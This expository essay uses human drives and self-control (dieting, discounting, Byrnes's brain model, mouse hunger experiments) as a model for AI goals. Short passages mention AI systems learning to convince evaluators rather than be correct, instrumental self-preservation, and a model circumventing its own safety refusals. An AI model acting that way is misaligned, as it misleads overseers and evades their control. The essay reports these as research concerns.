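# Human drives as a model for AI goals

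## What a drive is and how it is compared with an AI's goal

Human drives such as hunger, thirst and sexual desire are a common model for an AI's goals in writing on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their developers intend. People do not choose these drives, but they can notice them, predict what they will lead to and act to prevent it. Some writers take this as a warning that a capable AI may not keep the goals its developers trained it to pursue. Others find it hopeful, because an AI with bad goals might come to reject them. Still others look to human drives for ideas on how to build an AI's motivations.

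The simplest case is a dieter who wants to lose five kilograms but is hungry and has a cake in the kitchen. She knows from past evenings that she will eat it by midnight if she keeps it, so she gives it to a neighbour.

The story has three steps. She has a drive, hunger. She also has a self-model, a representation of her own drives and what they will make her do, which lets her predict that she will eat. She then takes an opposing action, chosen because she foresees the drive's effect and wants to prevent or weaken it. The earlier steps can occur without the later ones. A newborn is hungry without predicting anything, and many dieters correctly predict that they will eat a cake and then eat it. So evidence that a person or machine can describe its own tendencies is not yet evidence that it will do anything about them.

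Giving the cake away is also a precommitment, an opposing action taken in advance that removes or penalises a later option. The dieter may be just as hungry at midnight but can no longer eat the cake.

### Drives, needs and goals

A drive is a built-in process that makes some states or actions rewarding or unpleasant without any learning. Steven Byrnes's post *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026) uses "innate drive" in nearly this sense, for the root cause that makes some things motivating in themselves and others aversive. Byrnes contrasts drives with explicit goals, such as wanting to get out of debt. An explicit goal is an outcome that an agent represents and plans towards. Nobody is born with a concept of debt, so a person has to learn what debt is before she can have the goal of getting out of it.

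Psychologists used to define drives more narrowly. Berridge recounts in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that, for much of the twentieth century, the dominant theory treated a drive as an unpleasant state that pushes an animal to act, and relief from that state as the reward. Experiments then produced evidence against this theory. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein still ate their usual meals and soon became obese. Rats did not eat more in a place where they had often been hungry. But if they had also eaten there while hungry, a cue for the food could later make them eat even when they were full.

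Berridge concludes that hunger works mainly by increasing the pull of food and of anything that signals food. He separates this cue-triggered "wanting" from a cognitive kind based on memory and expectations about an action's results. The two usually favor the same action, but they conflict in the dieter, who wants the cake on seeing it and also wants to lose five kilograms. If he is right, giving the cake away helps by removing the cue as well as the calories.

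Hunger and thirst are tied to homeostasis. *Beyond canonical homeostasis* summarises the classical view of homeostasis as regulation that keeps key internal variables within a narrow range while outside conditions change. According to *Homeostasis as the Mechanism of Evolution*, this regulation needs a sensor to detect a change, an effector that can correct it, and negative feedback between the two. A thermostat has all three. Sexual desire fits the pattern less well because no bodily reserve runs low, and earlier theorists had to classify it under other forms of deprivation.

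Satiation is the fall in a drive's strength once its need is met. Nutrition researchers use the word more strictly. *Issues in Measuring and Interpreting Human Appetite* (Gibbons, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes satiation, which controls the size of a meal, from satiety, which governs the period after it. Under both definitions hunger has a stopping point, whereas a score that an AI system maximises need not have one. However, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes a learning model whose reward comes from correcting a bodily deficit.

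In reinforcement learning an agent tries actions, receives scores for them, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The reward function is the rule that scores the agent's states or actions during learning. It is easy to confuse with the agent's goal, which, if the agent has one, is something the agent itself represents and plans towards.

Goals can also be final or instrumental. An agent holds a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The dieter's goal of losing five kilograms is probably instrumental, a means to health or to looking a certain way. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix the two, because people specifying what they want tend to include their beliefs about how to get it.

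Evolution produced a similar mixture. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why people care about food for its own sake, when only offspring would seem to matter. Their answer is that a long evolutionary history has established that food is good for survival, but only the individual knows where the food is today. A built-in liking for food combines these two pieces of information.

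Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found the same thing in a simulation. Their agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, a stand-in for reproductive success, rose by one for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly increase fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The agent learned from a reward function separate from fitness, and the researchers tested 3,240 such functions. Many did better than any function based on fitness alone, and all of these penalised thirst. The penalty worked best at around 0.04, with rewards ranging from −1 to 1. Functions that made not being thirsty too rewarding kept the agent from getting thirsty but lowered its fitness.

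Making something rewarding in itself can therefore increase fitness, even if that thing is only a means to fitness. This result comes from a toy grid world and does not show how human thirst arose. But it shows why the reward function and the process that selects it need separate names, and that distinction matters for the comparisons below.

"Drive" has other senses in writing about AI. The "basic AI drives" of the older literature are instrumental goals, and *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists self-preservation among them. In this sense, an AI would protect itself because it cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, which is unlike being hungry. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses "drive" to mean whatever determines whether a system's current behaviour continues, stops or changes.

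### How a language model acquires tendencies

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text on an enormous collection of documents, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples that show how they want it to answer. Next, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. People can give the scores directly, or a reward function can. Developers may write that function by hand or, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes, train a second network to predict how a person would rate each answer.

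Training uses a reward function to adjust the model's weights. When someone later asks the finished model a question, it answers using those weights, and nothing needs to score the reply.

Those weights hold trained tendencies, which are dispositions that training has given the model whether or not its developers intended them. One is a habit of refusing dangerous requests, and another would be a habit of flattering the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviours training will produce, and it describes two ways the result can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the goal that people give a system only imperfectly represents what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at getting them right. In goal misgeneralisation,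 the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

In the coin case, the agent had a stable tendency, but it was not the one its trainers thought they were reinforcing. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the agent had a self-model or opposed anything.

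### Three comparisons that writers run together

The claim that human drives are like an AI's goals can mean at least three things, and acting against a drive means something different in each case.

| Name | The comparison | What "acting against the drive" would mean in an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution comparison | Evolution is to a drive as the training process is to an AI's goal | The AI pursues the goal it got from training, in a way that defeats what the training was for |
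| Reward comparison | A drive is to a person as a reward function is to a learning agent | The agent foresees what its reward function will reinforce, and avoids, blocks or alters it |
| Tendency comparison | A drive is to a person as a trained tendency is to a finished model | The model represents one of its own dispositions and acts to keep it from taking effect |

*Willpower, Human and Machine*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a short version of the evolution comparison. Evolution gave him hunger, and he worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening his fridge and eating a slice of cheese. Problems start when a drive separates from its evolutionary "purpose", as when people use contraception and so satisfy their sex drive without reproducing. A dieter resists a drive instead of satisfying it, so dieting is a poor illustration of this comparison, though the two often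 appear together.

"Purpose" is in quotation marks because evolution is not a person and has no goals. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* presses this objection but concedes that the argument still holds if it is reworded. In the reworded version, evolution resembles a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, and people do not try to minimise that loss.

Byrnes makes a more substantial objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human ability.) Evolution produced the brain's learning algorithm from scratch, but he expects engineers to write an AGI's learning algorithm. In his analogy, engineers take the place of evolution, and the human genome corresponds to the program's source code, learning within one lifetime to training, and the way an adult thinks and acts to the trained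 agent. His objection is about how AGI will be created, though he accepts that today's reinforcement learning shares a two-layer structure with evolution, in which an outer process edits an inner one.

His preferred matching leads to the reward comparison, which has a long history in computer science. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, likens the function that a learning system maximises to the machinery that delivers primary reward signals to an animal's nervous system. Singh and colleagues add that this machinery is inside the animal but outside the part that learns, so the learner's environment includes its own body's rewards. Opposing a drive in this sense means managing one's own future learning, as someone does when she refuses a first cigarette because she expects to enjoy it. A learning agent would do the equivalent if it avoided an experience because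 the resulting reward would change what it later pursued.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that training does not generally produce reward optimizers, by which he means agents that reliably pick the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. An agent that passes up reward may therefore never have been aiming at it, rather than having broken free of it. Turner limits the claim to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly from its scores, with no model of the world to plan in, so it applies less clearly to agents that plan. Still, the dieter is in a similar position, because she is tempted by cake rather than by a signal in her brain.

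The tendency comparison concerns the result of learning rather than the process. Alexander also makes this comparison in the same essay, suggesting that a person's sense of self may be a planning module that competes with older instincts, and that AI systems could end up similar. Training would first produce quick reflexes for a task, and a planner would form on top of them later. Since the planner would start out performing worse than the reflexes, the system might keep relying on them in some situations even after the planner had become the better guide. Future AIs might then have weakness of will. Alexander says he does not know how true this account is of people, and for machines it is a conjecture.

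Byrnes stresses that people keep learning while they think, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did not. A dieter who resists temptation for a month may end up with different habits. But if a model's weights stay fixed after training, resisting a tendency in one conversation does not weaken it in the next.

The tendency comparison is also the one in which the reader's sympathies matter most. Most people who hear about the dieter side with the diet. If a language model tends to flatter, opposing that tendency looks like progress. But the same ability could let a model foresee that it would refuse to help with a weapon and find a way around its refusal, which is exactly what its developers fear.

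### What the evidence has to settle

The dieter needed intelligence to foresee that the cake should leave the house. Whether her intelligence also gave her the wish to resist is disputed. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins describes an intelligent self trapped in a body that the old brain, an "ignorant brute", largely controls. Byrnes replies that all motivations, including high-minded ones, ultimately come from innate drives, and that Hawkins contradicts himself by also saying that the intelligent part has no goals of its own. If Byrnes is right, the dieter used reasoning to work out how to resist, but her motive came from some other drive, perhaps a wish for other people's approval. An AI would then not outgrow a bad goal merely by becoming more intelligent. It would need a competing motive, which would have to come from its design or training.

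One person who fasts for weeks proves that people can oppose a drive successfully. But to base a warning or a hope about AI on human drives, we also need to know how reliably people succeed, for how long, and whether they do so by resisting temptation or by avoiding it.

Human evidence might support the reward comparison but be of little use for understanding a finished language model, which has no bodily needs and may not be learning at all. Such a model has also been trained on many human accounts of temptation and resolve, so it could write a convincing forecast of its own lapses whether or not the forecast was related to what it did next.

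## Theories of how reasoning can oppose a drive

A dieter who gives away her cake may want to diet and to eat the cake at different times. She prefers the diet at two in the afternoon but would prefer the cake at midnight. This difference in timing explains much of the apparent conflict between her desires.

### Preferences that reverse as a reward gets closer

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who designed some of the first experiments on such reversals, traces them to the way people discount delayed rewards, that is, value them less because they are further off. Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, gives the present value of a reward as

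V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Plotted against delay, V traces a hyperbola, hence the name "hyperbolic discounting".

Suppose eating the cake at midnight is worth 50 to the dieter when she eats it, and sticking to the diet brings a result worth 100 three hours later. Let k be 1 per hour. At two in the afternoon, ten hours ahead, the cake is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the diet's result is worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so she prefers the diet. At midnight the cake is worth its full 50 and the diet's result only 100/4, or 25, so she prefers the cake. If D is the number of hours left until midnight, the two values are equal when 50/(1 + D) = 100/(4 + D), which gives D = 2. She changes her mind at ten in the evening, although she has learned nothing new about cake or dieting.

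Economists usually assume exponential discounting instead, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each hour of delay. The table compares the dieter with an exponential discounter for whom a reward keeps 90% of its value with each hour of delay.

| Hours before the cake | Hyperbolic: cake | Hyperbolic: diet | Exponential: cake | Exponential: diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 17.4 | 25.4 |
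| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.5 | 59.0 |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 45 | 65.6 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 72.9 |

The exponential discounter never reverses her preference because the delay before the cake, D, cancels out. If δ is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each hour of delay, the diet's value divided by the cake's is (100 × δ^(D+3)) / (50 × δ^D), which simplifies to 2δ³. She can still be imprudent, because if δ were below about 0.79 she would prefer the cake at every distance and never plan a diet. For the hyperbolic discounter, the ratio is 2(1 + D)/(4 + D), which is close to 2 when both rewards are far away and falls to 0.5 when the cake is available immediately.

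A dieter who does not foresee her reversal leaves the cake in the kitchen at two o'clock, expecting not to eat it. One who does foresee it knows that she is choosing between an evening that ends in cake, worth 4.5 to her now, and an evening that ends in the diet's result, worth 7.1. Giving the cake away gains her about 2.6, so it is worth doing if the trouble and expense matter less to her than that. She has to do it by ten o'clock, because after that she will no longer want to. An exponential discounter gains nothing by limiting her own options, since she will later choose what she would choose now.

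People give up money to restrict their own later choices. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) point to Christmas clubs, savings schemes that attracted savers even though they paid no interest for many years. But foreseeing a change in preference, they note, is not enough to justify preventing it. Someone who always prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner has no obvious reason to buy the fish unless he thinks his earlier preference is the better one. Another man in their examples does think so, because he orders too much whenever he is hungry and can smell the restaurant's kitchen, but would order the right amount if he telephoned at three. The discounting formula does not rank the dieter's afternoon opinion above her midnight one, so she has to rank them herself.

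Precommitment in the loose sense does not require a sophisticated mind. Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, choice and self-control*, let pigeons choose between two seconds' access to grain immediately and four seconds' access after a four-second wait. The pigeons always took the immediate reward. The experimenters then added an earlier choice between two options. After the same delay, one led to the original pair of rewards and the other led to the large reward only. When the delay was short, the pigeons kept both rewards available and then took the small one, but when it was long, they chose the option that removed the small, tempting reward.

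This is good evidence that reversals and their remedy do not depend on culture or on what subjects think an experimenter wants to hear, but it is weak evidence that a pigeon has a self-model. A bird that has been through both sequences many times could learn that one key leads to a little grain and the other to more grain slightly later, and discount the two accordingly, without representing its own weakness. The dieter, who may be buying her first cake, has no such history with the neighbour and has to work out what she herself will do.

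The hyperbola fits people less well. Ainslie cites studies of adults' financial choices in which an exponential curve fit about half of the subjects better. He replies that these adults presumably discounted hyperbolically as children and later learned to compensate. That may well be right, and he can point to a study of people giving up smoking whose curves were shallower after a year of abstinence. But the reply is also convenient, because it lets him count patient adults as people who learned to compensate rather than as counterexamples.

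Economists such as George Loewenstein offer a rival explanation, that people discount fairly steadily until something arouses hunger or desire, and then become much less patient. The smell of a cake seems to have this effect. But *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) describes people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years, and who often did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. Arousal can hardly explain an impulse to take money next year. Both explanations could apply to the dieter, since the sight of the cake could raise the 50 while the shrinking delay raises the cake's present value. The discounting theory is not specific to drives. It applies to money as well as to food, and includes hunger only as one source of A.

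### The planner and the doers

Shefrin and Thaler add the judgement that the formula leaves out. They model a person as an organisation with one planner and a series of doers, one for each period of time. Each doer controls what the person consumes in its period and cares only about the satisfaction that consumption brings. The planner cares about all the periods together and ranks whole lives by a function V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T), where Z_t is the satisfaction of the doer for period t. If the planner had complete control, the person would carry out the plan that scored highest. Usually there is conflict, and the planner has to manage the doers as a firm manages employees whose interests differ from its own.

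The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) listed this model among Thaler's contributions in its scientific background to his economics prize. Shefrin (2025) describes the version he and Thaler published in 1981 as the first formal economic model of a two-system approach to decisions. The model is attractive because it treats self-control as a familiar management problem, with familiar remedies such as rules and restricted budgets. Shefrin and Thaler claim only that people behave as if they had two sets of preferences, not that they have found a planner in the brain.

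The planner's values, represented by V, depend only on the doers' satisfactions. The planner may prefer a long series of moderate pleasures to a feast followed by illness, but it places no value on anything that would never satisfy a doer. So even in the best-known model of a far-sighted self governing a short-sighted one, the far-sighted self only weighs satisfactions that come from the doers, whom Shefrin and Thaler match with drives.

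Ainslie objects instead that the planner is the perfectly rational consumer of older economics under a new name. He argues that people are born impatient and must learn to be patient, so a theory of self-control ought to explain where a patient planner comes from.

### Resisting with the cake on the table

Giving the cake away at two o'clock takes no willpower, because that is what the dieter most wants to do then. It is harder to explain how anyone resists at midnight. *How is Willpower Possible?* (Sripada, 2012) illustrates the problem with Sally, a dieter who sees a key lime pie on a restaurant's dessert cart. If people who act intentionally always do what they most want to do, then Sally will eat the pie without trying to stop herself if she most wants the pie. If she most wants to stay on her diet, she will do so without needing willpower.

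Sripada discusses two existing solutions. Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith suggest that self-control at such moments is something that happens to a person. Sally might picture the pie as a lump of fat without deciding to, and the picture might weaken her desire. Alfred Mele thinks she can act deliberately as long as the act does not compete directly with the stronger desire. In his example, Ian is enjoying golf on television when he ought to be painting a shed. While he is still watching, he can order himself to get up, and the order may work.

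Sripada finds both theories too weak. People who resist temptation often describe an effort to push a desire away, which is odd if the helpful thoughts simply occur to them. He instead divides the mind into a deliberative system and an emotional one, and proposes that only the deliberative system can suppress desires, which allows a weaker desire to defeat a stronger one.

Ainslie tries to do without the division. In his account, Sally can resist by treating tonight's choice as a test of what she will do on many other nights. He calls this resolve. The dieter's numbers show how this could work. At eleven in the evening, an hour before she would eat, the cake is worth 25 to her and the diet's result 20. If she faces the same choice every night and adds up the values for tonight and the next ten nights, the eleven cakes come to 30.8 and the eleven diet results to 31.0, so she slightly prefers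 to diet. Adding up the nights would not change an exponential discounter's preference, because for her the ratio between the two rewards is the same every night.

There is a loophole, since eating the cake tonight and dieting from tomorrow is worth more to the dieter than dieting every night. Ainslie answers that she cannot simply assume she will diet tomorrow. If she eats tonight, she has evidence that she is someone who eats, and she expects less of the later rewards. He compares her successive selves to the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating once but both do worse if cheating becomes the rule. The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that tomorrow's self has no motive to punish tonight's. Ainslie accepts this but thinks punishment is unnecessary, because losing confidence in her future dieting has the same effect.

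At two o'clock, the dieter used her self-model only to predict what would happen if she kept the cake. In resolve, her prediction about herself also helps determine what she does, which can help or hinder her. Ainslie describes a student who loses her nerve in class, concludes that she cannot speak in public, and stops trying in order to protect her courage in other situations.

With the same figures, though, the cake is ahead by 25 at midnight itself, and even a whole year of later nights makes up only about half of that gap. To resist, the person would have to decide earlier, or the later rewards would have to count for more. Ainslie also admits that such self-prediction is very hard to study in a laboratory, where nobody's character is at stake.

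### Reason as a higher power

Sripada's account of a divided mind has old precedents. In the *Republic*, Plato observes that people are sometimes thirsty and still refuse to drink. He reasons that the same thing cannot pull towards a drink and away from it at once, so the soul must have separate parts, including appetite, which thirsts, and reason, which forbids drinking. He adds a third part, usually translated as "spirit", which loves honour, feels anger and tends to side with reason against appetite. In the *Phaedrus*, he represents the three parts as a charioteer, an obedient horse and an unruly horse.

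The modern version starts from evolution instead of the soul. Richard Dawkins argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that natural selection favours genes that promote their own copying, and that bodies are vehicles for those genes. But he also held that humans are the only animals that can rebel against their genes. The psychologist Keith Stanovich based his book *The Robot's Rebellion* on that claim.

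In the central thought experiment of Keith Stanovich's *The Robot's Rebellion*, as a review in Prospect retells it, someone wants to be frozen for 500 years and needs a robot to carry the body around and keep it safe. The owner cannot foresee every danger, so the robot has to be intelligent enough to solve problems for itself, but then it might start to pursue its own aims. Stanovich compares people to the robot and their genes to the sleeping owner.

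Stanovich describes two ways genes can control behaviour. On a short leash, they build in a specific response to a specific situation, like blinking when something flies at the eye. On a long leash, they equip the animal with general aims and the ability to work out how to reach them. He assigns most short-leash control to a large collection of fast, automatic systems, some inborn and some learned. A slower analytic system can reason about situations that have never occurred, and it can override the automatic ones. Someone who craves a chocolate bar can use what she knows about diet and health to resist buying it, though according to the review, the automatic systems often prevail.

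This describes what the dieter does, but it explains less well why she does it. Contraception, a favourite example of rebellion against the genes, satisfies a drive instead of opposing it. The shopper tempted by a chocolate bar is a better example because she does oppose a craving. But she does so in favour of a desire for what Sven Walter's review, also titled *The Robot's Rebellion*, calls "a healthy body and a long life", and the origin of that desire still needs to be explained.

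Stanovich sees some of the difficulty, since he accepts that reasoned goals may serve a person no better than cravings do. Ideas, like advertising slogans, can also spread by making people want to spread them. He therefore asks people to examine their goals as well as their impulses. Walter likes the book but finds its parts better argued than the whole. For instance, he doubts that automatic systems serving the genes can explain ordinary mistakes about probability, since it is unclear how such mistakes ever helped a gene. He adds that a student who makes these mistakes needs a class in probability more than she needs to override her automatic responses.

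Jeff Hawkins has a similar picture, in which an intelligent new brain is shackled to an old one. As Byrnes paraphrases him in *Two subsystems*, Hawkins thinks an artificial version of the new brain would be harmless because, like a map, it would have no goals. Byrnes answers that nobody plans to build only that part. A working AI would also need something to supply its motives, and its safety would depend on what that was. He also rejects the labels "old" and "new", because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of the structures that popular accounts rank by age.

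### Hume's objection and Frankfurt's second level

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone can never move anyone to act. He thought it could affect a desire in only two ways. It can show that the thing desired does not exist, as when a dieter discovers that the cake she wants is a plastic display model. Or it can show what causes what, for example that if she keeps a cake in the kitchen, she will eat it by midnight. If she did not care about her weight, her health or anything else the cake affects, neither discovery would give her a reason to refuse it.

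Hume also had an explanation for why people think otherwise. Calm passions, such as the love of life or kindness to children, may guide someone for decades without noticeable agitation. Because reasoning feels equally calm, people mistake these passions for reason. When they say that reason has defeated a passion, a calm passion has in fact defeated a violent one. This fits Stanovich's shopper quite well, because her wish for a long life is as much a desire as her craving, though a calmer one.

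If both sides of the conflict are desires, it is hard to say why the desire to diet should be more the dieter's own than the desire for cake. Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) proposes an answer based on second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have or to act on. Frankfurt imagines an addict who wants the drug but also wants to stop, and who wants the desire to stop to determine what he does. If he takes the drug, he acts against his own will in a sense that would not apply to an addict who was happy with his craving. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same conflicting desires but does not care which of them prevails.

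The unwilling addict and the wanton may behave identically, and Frankfurt's distinction captures the difference between them. It identifies which desire, if any, a person sides with, but does not explain how they came to side with it. Gary Watson objected in the 1970s that second-order desires are themselves just desires, and that a desire does not gain authority by being about another desire. For example, a man might want to be rid of his attraction to other men because he grew up among people who despised it. Few people today would say that this second-order desire represents his true self.

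### Byrnes's account

Steven Byrnes agrees with Hume and tries to explain the mechanism in the brain. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and learns from scratch during life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the drives and is mostly hardwired by genes. Its hardwired circuits have no access to learned concepts such as dieting, so something must translate between the two subsystems.

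In Byrnes's account the translation happens in steps, many times a minute:

1. The cortex settles on a thought, such as "I'll eat that cake".
2. A large set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, assesses the thought. Each predicts one simple signal that the Steering Subsystem deals in. One might predict a sweet taste within seconds.
3. Together the predictions form a kind of scorecard. The Steering Subsystem combines it with information of its own, for instance that the body is short of food, and produces an overall verdict of good or bad, which Byrnes calls valence.
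4. If the verdict is good, the thought stays, calls up further thoughts about how to carry it out and can start to control the muscles. If it is bad, the thought goes and another takes its place.
5. The predictors adjust to what actually happens, and the cortex learns to produce thoughts that score better.

The dieter can therefore think "I'll eat that cake" and, a moment later, "I'll take it next door", and both thoughts may score well. This makes Sripada's puzzle about Sally less difficult, because the puzzle assumed that her strongest desire stays the same for as long as the dessert cart is there. If the scores belong to thoughts, her strongest desire may change several times in that period.

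Byrnes applies the scheme to someone on a hunger strike for freedom. She might say that her desire to eat comes from her body and her desire for freedom comes from reason or her better self. Byrnes thinks that both desires come from innate drives, and that the conflict resembles being hungry and sleepy at once, when a person can eat or nap but not both. If someone objects that the striker wants freedom because it leads to something else, Byrnes asks why she wants that other thing. Eventually the answer has to be something that simply feels good or bad to her, and he thinks only a drive can make it feel that way.

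As Byrnes acknowledges, the comparison with sleepiness leaves out that nearly all the planning in a hunger strike supports one motive, whereas hunger and sleepiness are evenly matched. The striker may announce her strike in public so that giving up would be humiliating, but nobody plans ahead so that hunger will overcome her love of freedom. If both motives come from equally short-sighted circuits, this asymmetry needs explaining.

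Byrnes (2024), in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, explains how reasoning can oppose a drive by distinguishing thinking of a thing from thinking of oneself doing it. A smoker who is trying to quit may find the thought of a cigarette appealing, but not the thought of herself smoking. She can still carry out a quick, unreflective plan to get a cigarette. A cleverer plan would be to visit a friend who smokes, so that the smell would wear down her resolve. But to make that plan she has to think about her own mind, which brings up the unwelcome picture of herself as someone who smokes and spoils the plan.

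Thoughts about oneself carry this weight, he proposes, because people strongly associate them with how others would see them, which brings in social drives such as pride. A plan to restrict one's own future choices necessarily involves thinking about oneself, so pride influences it in a way that it does not influence absent-mindedly reaching for a biscuit. In *The Active Self*, Byrnes uses the same distinction to explain why people call some of their motives desires and treat others as urges that come from outside. His account resembles Plato's, in which spirit, the honour-loving part of the soul, usually sides with reason. Byrnes in effect keeps spirit and appetite but drops reason as a separate part of the soul.

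Byrnes explains willpower in a similar way. A man who doesn't want to get out of bed can think about getting up so intently that he doesn't notice how comfortable his pillow is. Byrnes suggests that this often fails because people innately dislike controlling their attention, and that this dislike evolved because a mind fixed on one thing misses others. He says he knows of no experiment that has tested this. Ainslie reaches a similar view of effort by a different argument. He thinks that suppressing a temptation is tiring because it keeps people from thinking about more rewarding things. An older theory instead treated willpower as a fuel that runs out, but when researchers repeated its key experiments with better controls, they found little or no depletion.

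The two subsystems are still not two agents. The Steering Subsystem neither understands the world nor makes plans, and the Learning Subsystem cannot keep a thought going unless the Steering Subsystem scores it well. Byrnes compares them to two gears in one machine. In his example, someone could plan surgery on her own Steering Subsystem to remove one of the drives it houses, and the Steering Subsystem could score that plan highly. It would not have been outwitted, because it had no position to defend.

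### What would count against it

Byrnes presents this as his current view and says that neuroscience has no consensus on such matters. He has rewritten the hunger-strike passage several times, most recently in June 2026. The obvious test of his view is whether "every motive traces to a drive" rules out any possible observation.

In that general form, the claim rules out very little, because it fits either outcome of a real hunger strike. A defender can say that the drives behind the striker's wish for freedom were stronger than her hunger if she holds out, or weaker if she eats. Byrnes also grants that nobody has a complete list of human drives, so a defender can add a drive to account for a motive that the known ones don't explain. The dislike of controlling attention that he proposes is an addition of this kind, though he does say how one might look for it in the brain.

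Byrnes's best general argument is that if the game-playing program MuZero had a reward function that always returned zero, it would make random moves forever and never come to pursue justice. This is convincing for a system that gets all its motives through reinforcement learning, but less so for one that learns in other ways. A language model gets no reward in its first stage of training, yet it still acquires definite dispositions. Whether those count as motives is debatable, but they show that his argument depends mostly on the premise about the brain. Someone who thought that children acquire some of their aims by imitation could accept everything Byrnes says about MuZero and still reject his conclusion about people.

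The more specific claims are easier to disprove. Byrnes points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, sociability and aggression, and he expects the same in people. If researchers could act on the human equivalents and found that this altered hunger and lust but never loyalty or the sense of fairness, the result would count against his view. That test is a long way off because, as he concedes, the human hypothalamus is nearly impossible to measure in the necessary detail. Experiments on hunger neurons in mice can show how a drive gets its force, but they provide little evidence about a wish for freedom.

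He also cites high-functioning sociopaths he has known, who could explain what honour requires but felt no pull towards it. A few acquaintances are weak evidence, but the claim can be tested. It would be false if an argument led someone without the usual social drives to care about strangers for their own sake.

The explanation of foresight may be the most testable part, because it makes planning depend on what a person would be proud of, whether or not that is good for her. It predicts that a young man who dislikes alcohol, but lives among people who admire heavy drinking, will plan ways to overcome his reluctance to drink. It also predicts that people who care little about others' opinions will precommit less, or for different purposes.

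Ainslie's curves could explain the asymmetry without pride. People make elaborate plans well ahead of time, when the larger, later reward looks better. Rachlin and Green's pigeons restricted their own choices under those conditions, presumably without pride. So pride is not necessary in the simplest cases, though it might still explain why people put so much effort into their plans. The two accounts differ on a smoker who spends a week arranging a secret weekend of cigarettes. On Ainslie's view, she should mostly want to smoke when a cigarette is near. Byrnes would have to say that she does not really mind the thought of herself smoking. Someone would have to ask her about this before the week began, or the explanation would only be a guess after the fact.

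## Laboratory experiments on hunger and self-control

Researchers can control hunger more precisely than any other drive, because they can switch it on in a mouse that has just eaten. They do this by activating AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus named after a protein they release. These cells, which people also have, become more active when the body is short of energy.

Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011), in *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, made AGRP neurons in mice sensitive to light, so that pulses of light inside the brain would make them fire. Mice that did not need food began eating voraciously within minutes. Activating only 800 neurons was enough, and the mice ate more when the light reached more neurons, pulsed faster or stayed on longer. According to a trade-magazine report, AOCS's *How to control eating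 behavior* (2011), they ate about twenty times as much in an hour as control mice.

The mice needed no training for this, and they ate rather than drank, so the cells do more than make a mouse restless until it happens to reach its food bowl. This comes close to isolating a drive, though the mice had learned over their lives what food was.

### Whether hunger is unpleasant

The light could have made the mice eat either by producing a bad feeling that eating relieves or by making food more attractive. Twentieth-century drive theorists favoured the first explanation. Berridge rejects it as the main explanation in his review, but Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015) found some evidence for it in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*.

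In one experiment, well-fed mice ate two flavours of gel with no nutritional value, one with a light on and the other with it off. The light activated AgRP neurons in eight of the mice but not in six control mice. Compared with the controls, those eight mice afterwards liked the first flavour less than they had before. Hungry mice came to prefer a flavour they had eaten while a drug silenced the neurons. They also came to prefer the side of a chamber where they had been while the drug was working. Well-fed mice developed no such preference for the place, presumably because they had little hunger to relieve.

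In another experiment, the light came on whenever a mouse entered one side of a chamber and turned off when the mouse left. Over seven sessions, twelve mice came to avoid that side. Mice also avoided the lit side when the light activated neurons in a different part of the brain that make them thirsty.

The unpleasantness was mild. Mice did not learn to dislike a saccharin solution they had drunk before the light came on, as they would have if it had made them feel sick. They also did not learn to press a lever or poke with their noses to turn the light off.

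A mouse that avoids the side of a chamber it associates with hunger is only a little like the dieter who gives away her cake. Like Rachlin and Green's pigeons, it could learn to do this without a self-model, and the failure with the lever weakens the resemblance further.

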